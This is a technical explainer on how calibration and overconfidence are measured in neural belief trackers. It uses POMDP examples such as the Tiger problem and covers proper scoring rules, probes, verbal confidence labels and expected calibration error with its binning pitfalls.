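# Overconfidence in neural belief trackers: how calibration is measured and where it fails

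## What a neural belief tracker does and what it means for one to be overconfident

A neural belief tracker is a neural network that reads a stream of observations and maintains a probability distribution over something those observations never show directly, such as what a caller wants from a booking system or which corridor a robot is in. The unobserved thing is called the hidden state, and the distribution over it is the tracker's belief. Dialogue systems, robots and software agents contain such trackers, and another component uses the belief to choose actions. A tracker is overconfident when, for example, the answers it gives a 95% probability are right less than 95% of the time. Overconfidence is different from inaccuracy, because a tracker can always rank the possible answers correctly from most to least likely and still give the top one far too high a probability.

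### Hidden states and the two-step update

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to artificial intelligence. The paper's opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction, so it can't be sure where it is.

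A POMDP describes such a situation with a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two tables of probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o after action a leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

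A belief b assigns each state s a probability b(s), and these add up to 1. After each action and observation the belief changes in two steps. The prediction step pushes the old belief through the transition table:

predicted(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The correction step multiplies each result by the chance that this state would have produced the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1 again:

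b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · predicted(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) · predicted(x)

This is Bayes' rule, applied once per observation. If T and O are the true probabilities of the environment and the starting belief is correct, the result is the exact posterior, the belief that the observations justify. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the exact posterior is also a complete summary of the past, so discarding the record of earlier actions and observations loses no information about the current state.

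Their smallest example shows both steps. Four cells lie in a row. The third is a goal that the robot would recognise, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, staying in place if a wall at either end blocks it. After one attempt, prediction gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. The robot does not see the goal, so correction sets the third cell to 0 and rescales the rest to give 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the robot tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the last cell rises to 0.736.

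The prediction step is easy to leave out by mistake. In *Belief-State Engine*, a preprint on attaching an exact Bayes filter to a language model, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report that their earlier algorithm omitted it and so computed a wrong posterior whenever the state could change between observations.

### Belief trackers and state trackers

A simpler design, called a state tracker, outputs only the most probable state, with no probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. "Fourth floor" is a reasonable best guess, but it leaves out the uncertainty about the floor, which is why the robot should probably stop and read a sign on the wall.

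In dialogue research, the two designs have competed directly. *Knowing What You Know* (van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues, 2020) noted that the best state trackers of the time got the complete dialogue state right in just over 55% of turns on MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations about restaurants, trains and the like. In the other 45% or so, they assigned full probability to a wrong state because they could not represent uncertainty. A belief tracker whose first choice is wrong can still assign some probability to the correct state, which the rest of the system can use. However, the paper also criticized the neural belief trackers then available as overconfident.

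A neural tracker learns the belief update from data instead of being given T and O. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next, to predict future observations from past observations and actions. They then trained a separate classifier to estimate the agent's position from that vector. In one episode in a small grid world, where the agent could see only a five-by-five patch around itself, the classifier's distribution stayed spread out until the top wall came into view at step 32, then immediately shrank to three neighbouring states. A Bayes filter would behave similarly. But a belief can narrow at the right moments and still narrow too far, and a few frames from one episode cannot rule that out.

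### The Tiger problem and a tracker that counts twice

Overconfidence is easier to judge in a problem whose exact posterior can be calculated by hand, such as the Tiger problem described by Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and can either listen or open a door. When it listens, it hears a growl from the left or the right, which matches the tiger's true side 85% of the time. The agent loses 1 point for listening, gains 10 for opening the safe door, and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. After a door is opened, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

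The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 on each door. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction step changes it. Suppose the growl comes from the left. The left door gets 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and the right door gets 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which rescale to 0.85 and 0.15. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reaches the same 0.85 with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of sampled states. Half the samples start behind each door, and after the growl about 85% of them are behind the left one.

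After a second growl from the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for the right, so the belief in the left door rises to 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, both doors get 0.85 × 0.15 and the belief returns to 0.5, although listening twice has reduced the agent's total reward by 2.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the probability of the left door divided by the probability of the right. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number.

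Suppose a faulty tracker counts every growl as two independent growls. It then multiplies the odds by 5.67 squared, about 32, for each actual growl.

| Growls heard | Exact posterior, left door | Double-counting tracker, left door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One from the left | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Two from the left | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| One from each side | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The double-counting tracker always favours the same door as the exact posterior, so a test that counted only how often its first choice was right would not detect its error. The error is in the probability it assigns to that door, 0.97 instead of 0.85, and the difference is large enough to make an agent open a door when it should listen again.

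### Temperature

The same fault has a simple form inside a neural network. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per possible answer, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied what happens when one first divides every logit by a number T, the temperature:

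p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten it, and the probabilities approach an even split as T grows. Lower temperatures sharpen it, and the top answer's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, including which comes first.

When there are two possible answers, dividing the logits by a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. In Tiger, this changes an exact posterior of 0.85 to 0.97 and one of 0.97 to 0.999, the same values the double-counting tracker gives. Applying a temperature of 2 to that tracker's output takes the square root of the odds and restores the exact posterior. The same temperature would lower a correct belief of 0.85 to 0.70.

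The match depends on the even prior. If the agent started with a probability of 0.8 that the tiger was on the left, one growl from the left would justify 0.958. Double counting squares only the evidence and gives 0.992, while a temperature of 0.5 squares the prior as well and gives 0.998. The match also requires applying the temperature only to the output. If the sharpened belief is used as the prior for the next update, every step squares the evidence from earlier growls again, and the tracker's confidence soon exceeds the double-counting tracker's.

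### Calibration and the two scores

Whether 0.97 is too high is a question about frequencies. The definition in Guo and colleagues' calibration paper begins with confidence, the probability that a system gives to its top answer. A perfectly calibrated system satisfies

P(top answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p

so that of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. One growl and one opened door cannot settle it, but a thousand can. The double-counting tracker has confidence 0.97 after a single growl and is right 85% of the time, so it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. The exact posterior flattened to 0.70 errs the other way and is underconfident.

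A tester also needs a measure of a belief's overall quality, and two are in common use. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the tracker gave to the true answer. After one growl, a tracker that gives probability 0.85 to what the growl indicates has a log loss of 0.16 if the growl was honest and 1.90 if it was misleading. For the double-counting tracker, the losses are 0.03 and 3.50. Most classifiers also train on average log loss, under the name cross-entropy, by adjusting the network's weights to lower it over examples whose true answer is known. Only the true conditional distribution achieves the lowest expected log loss, so a network that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the exact posterior. Finite training data and very flexible networks make this harder to achieve.

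The Brier score for a yes/no claim such as "the tiger is behind the left door" is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A tracker that always outputs 0.5 always scores 0.25. Some papers, including Chattopadhayay and Halder's, sum the squared error over all the possible answers. Tiger has two, so this doubles every score, and a 50/50 belief scores 0.5 in their tables.

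Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) explain in *Beyond calibration* that both scores are strictly proper, which means a system gets its best average score only by giving the true probabilities. Overstating or understating its confidence therefore worsens its average score. The expected scores after one growl are as follows.

| Tracker | Confidence | Share right | Log loss | Brier score (yes/no) |
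|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.85 | 85% | 0.42 | 0.1275 |
| Double-counting | 0.97 | 85% | 0.55 | 0.1419 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.2500 |

### Agreement with outcomes and agreement with the exact posterior

The tracker in the last row of the table stays at 0.5 regardless of the growls. It has the worst scores of the three but is perfectly calibrated, because the tiger is behind the left door half the time. Chattopadhayay and Halder in effect built this tracker when they removed the correction step from their filter and let GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, choose actions from the resulting belief. The belief stayed at 50/50, and in 23 of 25 episodes the agent was still listening when time ran out. Twenty-five episodes is a small sample, but the arithmetic alone shows that the belief cannot move.

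A belief can be judged by whether it agrees with outcomes, which is calibration, or by whether it matches the exact posterior for each history. If T, O and the starting belief are right, matching the posterior implies calibration, so across all the histories that lead to a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is in a given place, it is there 85% of the time. But a calibrated belief may not match the posterior, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates with coins. A predictor may give 50% for heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases, and calibration alone does not distinguish these cases.

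A tracker that uses some of the evidence can also be calibrated without matching the exact posterior. Suppose a Tiger tracker uses the first growl and ignores the second, so that after two growls it still assigns probability 0.85 to the side the first growl indicated. It is right 85% of the time and therefore calibrated, and the exact posterior is no more accurate on average. But 0.85 is not the exact posterior for either kind of history. When the growls agree, which happens in 74.5% of cases, the exact posterior is 0.97, and when they conflict it is 0.5. The tracker is therefore underconfident when the growls agree and badly overconfident when they conflict, but these errors cancel when all cases are averaged together.

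Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical version. Among patients to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6, 60% do have cancer, but the group may consist of some patients who are certain to have it and others whose risk is only 20%. They call the resulting error the grouping loss, and they use a known decomposition of proper scores to separate it from miscalibration:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

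The calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. The grouping loss measures how much the true posterior varies among cases that receive the same stated probability. The irreducible loss remains even with the exact posterior, because growls sometimes indicate the wrong door. In Tiger after one growl, with the yes/no Brier score, the irreducible loss is 0.1275 for every tracker. The double-counting tracker adds 0.0144 of calibration loss and no grouping loss, while a tracker that always states 0.5 adds 0.1225 of grouping loss and no calibration loss. The double-counting tracker, though overconfident, therefore has a much lower total loss. A test of calibration alone would rank the constant 0.5 higher.

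In Tiger anyone can compute these parts because the exact posterior is known. Nobody has T and O for a person booking a train, and the total score doesn't show how large each part is. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from nearly perfect probabilities on a hard problem or from poor ones on an easy problem. To get a lower bound on the grouping loss, they take the cases that share a stated probability, divide them into regions by their input features, and check whether the observed frequencies differ between regions. If the cases at 0.7 split into one region with an observed frequency of 0.6 and another with 0.8, there must be some grouping loss. With this method they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data. A bound near zero is only weak evidence that there is no grouping loss, since a different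 division of the same cases might have shown a difference.

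## Getting a probability distribution out of the tracker

Measuring calibration means comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, so a tester first has to decide which numbers count as the tracker's stated belief. Some trackers output a probability for every possible state. In others, the belief exists only as a vector inside a recurrent network, a collection of sampled states, or sentences from a language model. The tester has to convert these into probabilities before scoring them, and the conversion can create apparent overconfidence or hide real overconfidence.

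### Output layers

The easiest tracker to test ends in a softmax over a fixed list of states. At each step the tester records the full probability vector and later scores it against the true state, as *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does with the Brier score and the log loss. The main precaution is to record the vector that the rest of the system receives. If the deployed system applies a temperature or drops unlikely states, a score computed from the raw softmax evaluates probabilities that the system doesn't use.

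A language model's output layer also gives probabilities, but for tokens (words and pieces of words) rather than states. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions spread among language models. They asked each model whether a medical statement was correct, incorrect or neither, numbered the options 1, 2 and 3, and took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the model's belief in "correct" and "incorrect". They assigned all the remaining probability to "neither", including the probability of every token that isn't an answer.

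Suppose a model gives 0.55 to "1", 0.15 to "2", 0.10 to "3" (neither) and 0.20 to other tokens. This rule counts the other tokens as "neither", so the model's confidence is 0.55 and "neither" gets 0.30. If the tester instead divides the three options' probabilities by their total of 0.80, the confidence rises to 0.69 and "neither" drops to 0.125. The same output could look underconfident under the first rule and overconfident under the second, so the tester should choose the rule before seeing the results.

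Token probabilities can also follow the wording of a prompt more closely than its evidence. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes a model that was given a prior, five pieces of evidence and definitions of three states. The model put nearly all of its probability on state B, for which the prompt contained two literal cues, but a reference posterior that combined the prior with all five pieces of evidence favoured state A. A correction fitted on separate data recovered much of the probability missing from state A. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats all such probabilities as raw input to a fitted correction rather than as the posterior.

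Correcting a tracker's probabilities before scoring them changes what the score measures. *LProp* (2026) trains a reader that estimates the probability of failure from a language-model agent's internal states. Before computing Brier scores, it fits a two-parameter sigmoid curve to between 103 and 123 development examples, both for its own reader and for the competing methods. The curve always slopes upwards, so it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, but it can remove general overconfidence. The resulting scores put the methods on a common scale, but they can't show whether the raw outputs were overconfident.

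### Hidden vectors and probes

A recurrent network that learned to predict observations or to collect reward may have no output for the hidden state. In that case, the tester trains a second network, called a probe, to predict the true state from the hidden vector, and scores the probe's probabilities. Guo and colleagues used a probe to obtain the grid-world beliefs described earlier, and also probed networks in three-dimensional rooms and mazes. They kept the probe's training signal from reaching the recurrent network, so that training the probe could not change the hidden vector.

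The score then depends on both networks. For the log loss there is an exact way to divide it. Let s be the true state, h the hidden vector and q(s | h) the probe's probabilities. Since h depends only on the history of actions and observations,

expected log loss = H(s | history) + I(s ; history | h) + E[KL(p(s | h) ‖ q(s | h))]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even under the exact posterior. The second is the representation error, the information about the state that is in the history but not in the hidden vector. The third is the probe error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the extra log loss from using the probe's probabilities q instead of p(s | h), the best probabilities obtainable from the vector.

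In Tiger, suppose the hidden vector holds a single number d, the count of growls from the left minus the count from the right. The log-odds of the exact posterior are 1.73 × d, so a probe can recover that posterior by multiplying d by 1.73 and converting the result to a probability. If the probe has learned a weight of 3.47 instead, it gives 0.97 after one growl, like the double-counting tracker, even though the hidden vector contains no error. If the vector holds only the latest growl, even the best possible probe gives just 0.85 after three growls from the left, when the exact posterior is 0.995.

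That 0.85 is still calibrated, like the belief of the earlier tracker that ignored the second growl, because the best reading p(s | h) always equals the frequency of each state among all cases with the same hidden vector. So if a probe is overconfident on data like its training data, the error is in the probe. On such data, a defective vector loses information about the state. It can make a good probe overconfident only when the data change and the old relation between vector and state no longer holds.

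A large probe trained on few episodes can fit chance patterns in them and become far too confident, in which case its loss will be much higher on new episodes. Guo and colleagues computed their losses on newly generated episodes. In a room where the objects always lay in the same places, the loss for object positions was between 0.040 and 0.049 for all five versions of the training method, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 in a room with random positions. They concluded that the probe for the first room had probably memorised the positions without using the hidden vector. New episodes in the same room can't reveal this, but a control probe that receives a constant in place of the vector would.

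The size of the probe matters too. Suppose the hidden vector in Tiger holds the posterior probability itself, 0.85 after one growl from the left and 0.97 after two. A simple probe that subtracts 0.5, multiplies by one weight and applies the softmax can't reproduce both values. With a weight of 6 it gives 0.89 and 0.94, overconfident after one growl and underconfident after two. A probe with an additional layer could learn the right curve. A tester can therefore train probes of several sizes on the same data and compare their losses on fresh episodes:

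- If the loss falls as the probes get larger, the small ones lacked capacity.
- If the training loss keeps falling while the loss on fresh episodes rises, the larger probes are overfitting.
- If the loss levels off well above that of the exact posterior, the vector has probably lost information.

A large probe can also compute a belief that the tracker never computed. If the vector only stored a list of growls, a big enough probe could learn Bayes' rule and calculate the exact posterior from that list. Its good score would show that the vector still contained the evidence, but not that the tracker had combined it into a belief.

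An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that a probe's loss depends on the representation it reads, though they did not compare probes of different sizes. They put two objects at random positions in a small room. In one version the objects did nothing, and in the other, touching one sent the agent back to its starting point. Under their best method, the loss for object positions was 0.164 in the first version and 0.086 in the second. The hidden vector apparently held more information about objects that affected future observations, although the teleporting also changed where the agent spent its time.

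### Mutual information between hidden states and beliefs

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) compared hidden vectors directly with beliefs. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the future reward of each action, without giving the networks beliefs as targets. They knew the true probabilities of every environment, so they could calculate the correct belief.

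One environment was the T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a treasure on one side. The agent learns the correct side at the start and has to remember it until it reaches the junction. The maze has a finite number of states, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. In Mountain Hike, an agent crosses continuous terrain with only a noisy altitude reading. Computing the exact posterior is impractical there, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter.

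They measured the mutual information between the hidden vector h and the belief b:

I(h ; b) = E[log₂ (p(h, b) / (p(h) · p(b)))]

The mutual information between the hidden vector and the belief is zero when the vector contains no information about the belief, and it grows as the vector narrows down what the belief could be. To estimate it, the researchers trained another network to distinguish matching pairs of vectors and beliefs from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A weak estimator could therefore underestimate it, much as a weak probe can.

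Mutual information and reward rose together during training. In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82 in that maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four settings. When the researchers added variables irrelevant to reward, information about them fell during training. A probe for such a variable may therefore do badly because the network has discarded information about it.

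These results show that information about the belief is present, but not that any stated probability is calibrated. Replacing each belief with a different one doesn't change mutual information, as long as distinct beliefs stay distinct. In Tiger, the double-counting tracker's belief and the exact posterior determine each other, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, even though the tracker is overconfident. The 6.5-bit figure also comes from a maze without random movement, where the exact belief always gives one state a probability of 1, so there was no uncertainty to represent.

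### Samples and particles

Some trackers, including particle filters and latent-variable models, represent a belief by drawing samples. Latent-variable models are neural networks that draw random values for quantities they can't observe. If each sample specifies a state, the tester can use the share of samples in each state as its probability. If the samples are weighted, the tester has to add up the weights of the samples in each state instead.

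Too few samples can make a correct tracker look overconfident. After one growl in Tiger, ten independent samples from the exact posterior all fall behind the indicated door 20% of the time, and the tester then records 100% confidence in a door that is right 85% of the time. The expected yes/no Brier score from N samples is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/N), where p is the exact posterior. With p = 0.85 and ten samples, this is 0.140, almost as bad as the double-counting tracker's 0.142. With a hundred samples it falls to 0.129, close to the exact posterior's 0.1275.

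The log loss is more sensitive. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is behind the right door is still 0.03, but 74% of the time, ten samples will all put it behind the left door. In those cases, if the tiger is behind the right door, the estimated probability of the true state is zero and the log loss is infinite. The tester can draw more samples until the score stops changing. A particle filter may need many more samples than expected, because repeated resampling can fill the set with copies of a few states.

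The sampled values in a latent-variable model often have no predefined meaning, so the tester needs a decoder to turn them into states, and the decoder can introduce errors just as a probe can. Many of these models produce one distribution before an observation and another after it, like the prediction and correction steps of a Bayes filter. Scoring the earlier distribution would make the tracker look less informed than it is.

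### Claims with verbal labels

Language-model agents can write their beliefs as text. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two language models. One maintains a list of short claims about the environment, such as what is behind a door, and the other chooses actions from the goal, the claims and the latest observation. Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The two models learned together on text adventure games.

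The labels seem to help the agent. When the researchers allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", average success across three types of game fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 72.8% to 68.3% with the older Qwen2.5-3B. But success rates measure how useful the labels are to the action model, which could learn what "probable" means in practice even if the label matched no particular frequency.

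To measure calibration, Singh and colleagues turned the labels into numbers. They list five of the values:

| Label | Meaning in the agent's instructions | Probability used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Directly observed this turn | 1.0 |
| Probable | Inferred from the goal or a strong pattern | 0.75 |
| Possible | Not visited, but some reason to believe it | 0.50 |
| Doubtful | Contradicting evidence exists | 0.25 |
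| Unknown | No evidence | 0.0 |

A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, then judged whether each claim was true. It was given the real state of the game, which makes judging easier, but it had also supplied part of the reward during training. Any systematic mistake it made would affect both what the agent learned and how well the agent appeared to perform.

The average Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. Lower scores are better, and a tracker that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 throughout. The paper wrongly describes its result as well below this chance level.

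The fall doesn't show that the labels became better calibrated, either, because the agent had more easy claims to make and its score on the rest did not improve. The share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%, and at least 95% of them were true both early and late, so each contributed 0.05 or less on average. By these figures, the other claims averaged about 0.5 at the start and between 0.53 and 0.58 at step 14.

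Part of the poor result comes from how "unknown" is scored. The agent is told to use this label when there is no evidence, but the scoring gives it a probability of 0, which is lower than the probability for "doubtful" claims, which have evidence against them. The judge found 68% of "unknown" claims true early on and 54% later, and Singh and colleagues interpreted the gap between these rates and zero as underconfidence. If "unknown" were scored as 0.5, the gap would shrink from 68 points to 18 early on and from 54 to 4 later. The Brier score for these claims would be 0.25 in both periods, instead of 0.68 and 0.54. If a third of the early claims had this label, the change would reduce the overall score from 0.40 to about 0.26.

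Even 0.5 is a guess, because some of these sentences aren't claims with a probability. "The location of the cookbook is unknown" is true as a description of what the agent knows, while "whether the shelf contains any items is unknown" doesn't assert either possibility. Some underconfidence may remain after these corrections, since the paper also mentions claims labelled "possible" that are true 84% of the time.

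The training reward could also distort the labels. One part of it is highest when the agent uses all seven labels equally often, whatever the evidence. Another part gives only half credit for a true claim marked "unknown" if the fact is visible in the game's full state, even when the agent has had no chance to see it. A cleaner test would ask the agent the same questions at every step and estimate the meaning of each label from separate episodes.

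### Stated numbers and sets

Asking for numbers avoids having to translate labels, but those numbers may not be probabilities in the sense that calibration requires. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a memory that stores several possible conclusions, each with its own value p. An observation that supports a conclusion with strength Δ raises its value to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. Starting from 0.5, three observations of strength 0.5 raise the value to 0.94. The formula has no separate term for how likely the observation would be if the conclusion were false, and the values for competing conclusions need not add up to 1. Liao and colleagues say that the values are not posterior probabilities. A tester could still score each value as a yes/no forecast, but could not score the set as a single probability distribution.

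Some agents list the possible answers without giving probabilities. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) computes the exact posterior in a simulator and checks which answers an agent lists as still possible. If the evidence allows cups 2 and 4, "cups 2, 4" is exact, "cup 4" is too narrow and "all" is too wide. A list that is too narrow is extreme overconfidence because it rules out an answer that could be true. The test can't detect milder overconfidence, such as giving cup 4 a 90% chance when the exact posterior is 60%.

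Earlier research on confidence in language models mostly used single questions. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that good calibration on such questions doesn't show that a model can maintain a calibrated belief about a hidden state over many steps. Two studies from 2026 used games to test this ability more directly.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested language models on a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status between pieces. On each turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, giving a probability for each and assigning the remainder to all other pieces. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, captured a piece it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being royal, the piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. Four other model configurations were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each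 made only 8 to 24 of them.

The captures are a biased sample, because an easily captured piece is less likely to be the royal one. Joshi therefore also scored every turn after the opening on which the model gave a valid answer, and Gemini still did worse than a belief spread evenly over the opponent's pieces. This is evidence of overconfidence, but not that Gemini overlooked usable clues, because even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the even spread. The scores also leave out turns without a valid answer, and the share of valid answers dropped from 86% early in the game to 48% in the middle.

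Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for their beliefs in five small games, including two forms of poker. They compared the answers with the posterior that would be correct against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They rejected the KL divergence because it becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to a possible state, as these models sometimes did.

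The models' stated beliefs were on average between 0.250 and 0.288 from the reference posterior. A prior that ignored all evidence from play came closer, at 0.17 to 0.23. These distances show that the stated beliefs were inaccurate, but not whether they were too confident. The reference posterior was also exact for only one of the four opponents. Kingston and colleagues withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, for example where a model stated the same belief and took the same action in situations that called for different beliefs.

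### Whether a stated belief is the one in use

The belief a model states may not guide its actions. Kingston and colleagues asked for the action and the belief in separate prompts. In games where the action responded to the situation, it matched the best response to the stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance for one model, 17 points more often for another, and slightly less often than chance for the third. The two prompts described the opponent differently, which might explain some of the mismatch. Joshi asked for both in a single reply, but asking for a belief could influence the move.

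*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing how the model makes its choices. The test uses the model's stated probability that a condition is present, the model's action, and whether the condition is actually present. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to its decision, the action should give no further information about whether the condition is present. Suppose a model outputs 30% for two groups of patients but treats only one group, and the condition turns out to be more common in that group. The model's choice then reflected information that the 30% left out, so a calibration test of the 30% would not test the belief behind the treatment.

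## Scoring a belief over a few possible answers

The standard way to measure calibration is to group a tracker's predictions by confidence and check how often each group was right. This works well when each group has many predictions and covers a narrow range of confidence. On real test sets, it can miss overconfidence or report calibration errors even for a perfect tracker. Better estimators reduce both problems, but no calibration measure can detect a tracker that is calibrated only because it ignores the evidence, so the tester also needs a proper scoring rule.

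### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

In their calibration paper, Guo and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into equal-width bins from 0 to 1. For each bin, they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of predictions that were right. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated tracker's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

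The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a dialogue tracker follows one variable, the service a caller wants, for 1,000 turns. (With many variables, the tester would first have to define a joint confidence.)

| Turns | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
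|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 | 0.150 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.195. It uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't show whether the tracker is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, the tester computes the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.850 − 0.655 = +0.195, and a positive value means overconfidence.

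The two numbers agree here because no group is underconfident. If the tracker had been right on 80% of the last 100 turns, the ECE would have risen to 0.220 and the signed gap would have fallen to 0.170. A signed gap well below the ECE therefore indicates that the tracker is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk applications. It is 0.25 in this example, but if one bin is nearly empty, the value can easily be due to chance. They point out that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a histogram of confidence should go with it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, has two histograms under each diagram, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. A cross marks the average confidence and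 accuracy, and its vertical distance from the diagonal is the signed gap.

### Errors that bins hide or create

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.75 to 0.85. Half its predictions have confidence 0.78 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.82 and are right 60% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the measured gap is zero. If the tester splits the bin at 0.80, the gap is 0.22 in each new bin.

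If every prediction in the bin had a confidence of exactly 0.80, splitting the bin would not help. The tracker would be calibrated by definition, and the difference between the two kinds of case would be grouping loss.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the calibration error but never raise it. They also measured a corrected image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Some of that increase could come from sampling error, which also grows with the number of bins.

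Sampling error can make even a perfectly calibrated tracker look miscalibrated. If a bin contains 25 predictions, each with confidence 0.5 and a true probability of 0.5, the share of right answers varies by chance and differs from 0.5 by about 0.08 on average. These gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE uses their absolute values. The average gap falls to about 0.04 with 100 predictions per bin and 0.008 with 2,500.

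For the 1,000 turns above, a calibrated tracker with the same three confidence levels would have an average ECE of about 0.014, so chance can't explain 0.195. But an ECE of 0.02 on the same number of turns would be weak evidence of miscalibration. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests that use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that the bias can also lead a tester to choose the wrong model. It expands ECE as "estimated calibration error" because the binned figure isn't a true expectation.

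A tracker can also have zero ECE without using the conversation at all. If 60% of callers want a restaurant, 30% a hotel and 10% a taxi, a tracker can assign those three probabilities on every turn. Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time. It is calibrated, like the Tiger tracker that always gives 0.5, and its ECE would still be zero with better binning.

### Equal-count bins, debiasing and bootstrap intervals

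Neural networks tend to give high confidence, so with equal-width bins, most predictions can fall into one or two bins, which then determine most of the ECE. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recommend setting the boundaries so that every bin contains the same number of predictions. In their experiments, the ranking of correction methods depended less on the number of bins with these boundaries than with equal-width ones.

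Equal-count bins can become very wide where predictions are rare. If 95% of a tracker's confidences exceed 0.9 and there are ten bins, the lowest bin contains all the remaining predictions and some above 0.9. Opposite errors at 0.5 and 0.85 can then cancel.

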